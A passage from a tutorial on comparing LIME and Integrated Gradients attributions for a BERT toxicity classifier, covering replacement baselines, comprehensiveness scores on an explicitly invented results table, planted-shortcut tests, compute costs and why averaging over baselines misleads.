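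It also helps to check that two methods have converged before interpreting a difference between them. Sarpong and Commey suggest confirming that the methods explain the same output in the same units, comparing their definitions of absence, and then rerunning each with a larger budget. One should say that the methods disagree only if the outputs, units and definitions match and the reruns give the same results as before. For IG, Captum can report how far the attributions are from satisfying completeness, which is a quick test of whether its default 50 steps are enough, but this option is off by default.

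### LIME or IG for a toxicity classifier?

Suppose a company has a BERT classifier that labels comments as toxic. The company suspects that the classifier relies on words that are common in toxic comments but don't make them toxic, such as the name of a frequently insulted group. It wants to know whether LIME or IG is better at finding these words.

Counting how often each word occurs in toxic and harmless training comments shows which words predict the label in the data, without any attribution method. Attributions can then help show whether the classifier uses those words.

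The company wants to know whether the classifier would still label a comment toxic without the group's name. Deleting the name may break the grammar, replacing it with a mask token produces text no user would type, and replacing it with another word adds a new meaning. None of these rules produces quite the comment someone would have written without the name, so the company uses all three and doesn't choose a main one.

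Both methods use the mask token for absent words. The metric is comprehensiveness, with the top 20 per cent of words removed, and the company tests five classifiers with different training seeds on 500 comments. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Ranking | Deletion | Mask token | Words from other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found by search | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| LIME | **0.41** | 0.36 | **0.33** |
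| IG | 0.35 | **0.43** | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| LIME minus IG (95% interval) | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.04) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |

The company computes the intervals by comparing the two methods on the same comments and resampling both the comments and the classifiers. Treating the results as 2,500 independent comments would make the intervals too narrow, because each classifier's peculiarities affect the results for every comment scored with it. Five seeds still give only a rough estimate of how much classifiers vary.

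The table would permit a conclusion like this:

Under all three replacement rules, removing the words that LIME or IG identified lowered the classifiers' confidence much more than removing random words. LIME scored higher with deletion, and IG scored higher with mask tokens. When the replacements were words from other comments, the difference between the two methods was within the uncertainty, so these scores do not show which method is more faithful.

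LIME's lead in two of the three columns doesn't show that it is better. One of those leads could be due to chance, and the count depends on which rules the company included. The reversal also doesn't show that the methods are equally good. One may be much better at finding group names, which comprehensiveness doesn't measure separately. Comprehensiveness also rewards finding insults, so a method could score well and miss every group name.

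The company should therefore also run a planted test. It could invent a group name, insert it into training comments so that 90 per cent of the comments containing it are toxic, and train a new classifier. Swapping the name for a neutral word in test comments would show whether the classifier relies on it. If it does, the company can check how high each method ranks the name. Its staff can discard false leads, so, like Subhash and colleagues' scientist, they should care more whether the name reliably appears among the top five words than whether it comes first.

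LIME seems the better starting point until the company has its own results, because it beat IG with a mask-token baseline on all three kinds of shortcut in Bastings and colleagues' tests with BERT on toxic comments.

### What the procedure costs

Extra replacement rules take little computation. Suppose that, to explain one comment, LIME runs the classifier on 1,000 altered copies and IG runs it 50 times, forwards and backwards. Scoring LIME, IG and the random ranking under three rules takes only nine more runs, plus one for the intact comment.

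The search takes more computation. To choose ten words out of 50, a search that keeps one partial ranking needs $50 + 49 + \dots + 41 = 455$ runs for each rule, or 1,365 for all three. The whole comparison needs about 2,400 runs per comment for each classifier, or about six million for 500 comments and five classifiers. At roughly 800 runs a second, the rate implied by Edin and colleagues' timings for BERT on an A100 GPU, this would take a little over two hours, not counting the training of the classifiers.

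Running all of these checks may take too much compute for a language model with many billions of parameters. The search and the extra training seeds are the first things to reduce. A search on 50 texts still gives a rough estimate of the highest possible score, and a study of one trained model is fine if it makes claims only about that model. There is little reason to drop the random ranking or the additional replacement rules.

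### Why not average over the baselines?

Averaging the table's columns into a single number hides the choice of baseline, because the result depends on which rules are included. In the invented example, LIME averages 0.367 and IG 0.363. Suppose the company adds padding tokens as a fourth rule and they behave much like mask tokens, with scores of 0.35 for LIME and 0.42 for IG. The averages become 0.363 and 0.378, so IG now leads even though the classifier and the explanations are the same.

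Averaging over reference inputs has a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey suggest this as a way to reduce a method's sensitivity to its reference. For a linear model, the average of IG's attributions over several references $b$ is

$$w_i(x_i - \bar{b}_i),$$

where $\bar{b}_i$ is the average reference value of feature $i$. This is just IG from the average reference. In the earlier example with the references $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, the average attributions are $(3, 2.5, 2)$, which rank the features 1, 2, 3. Neither reference gave this order on its own. Its deletion scores are 8 with the first filler and 14 with the second, whereas the best possible scores are 7 and 13.

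That may be an acceptable compromise, particularly if the references are meaningful. For instance, a company could draw them from comments its moderators had approved. The attributions would then explain how a comment differs from typical approved ones, and the company would have to report the set of approved comments as part of the question.

When reporting metrics, it is better to publish a separate column for each rule. A researcher still has to choose which rules to include and could leave out an inconvenient one. But readers can see which rules were included, and anyone with the classifier and the rankings can add a missing one by running the classifier a few more times per comment.
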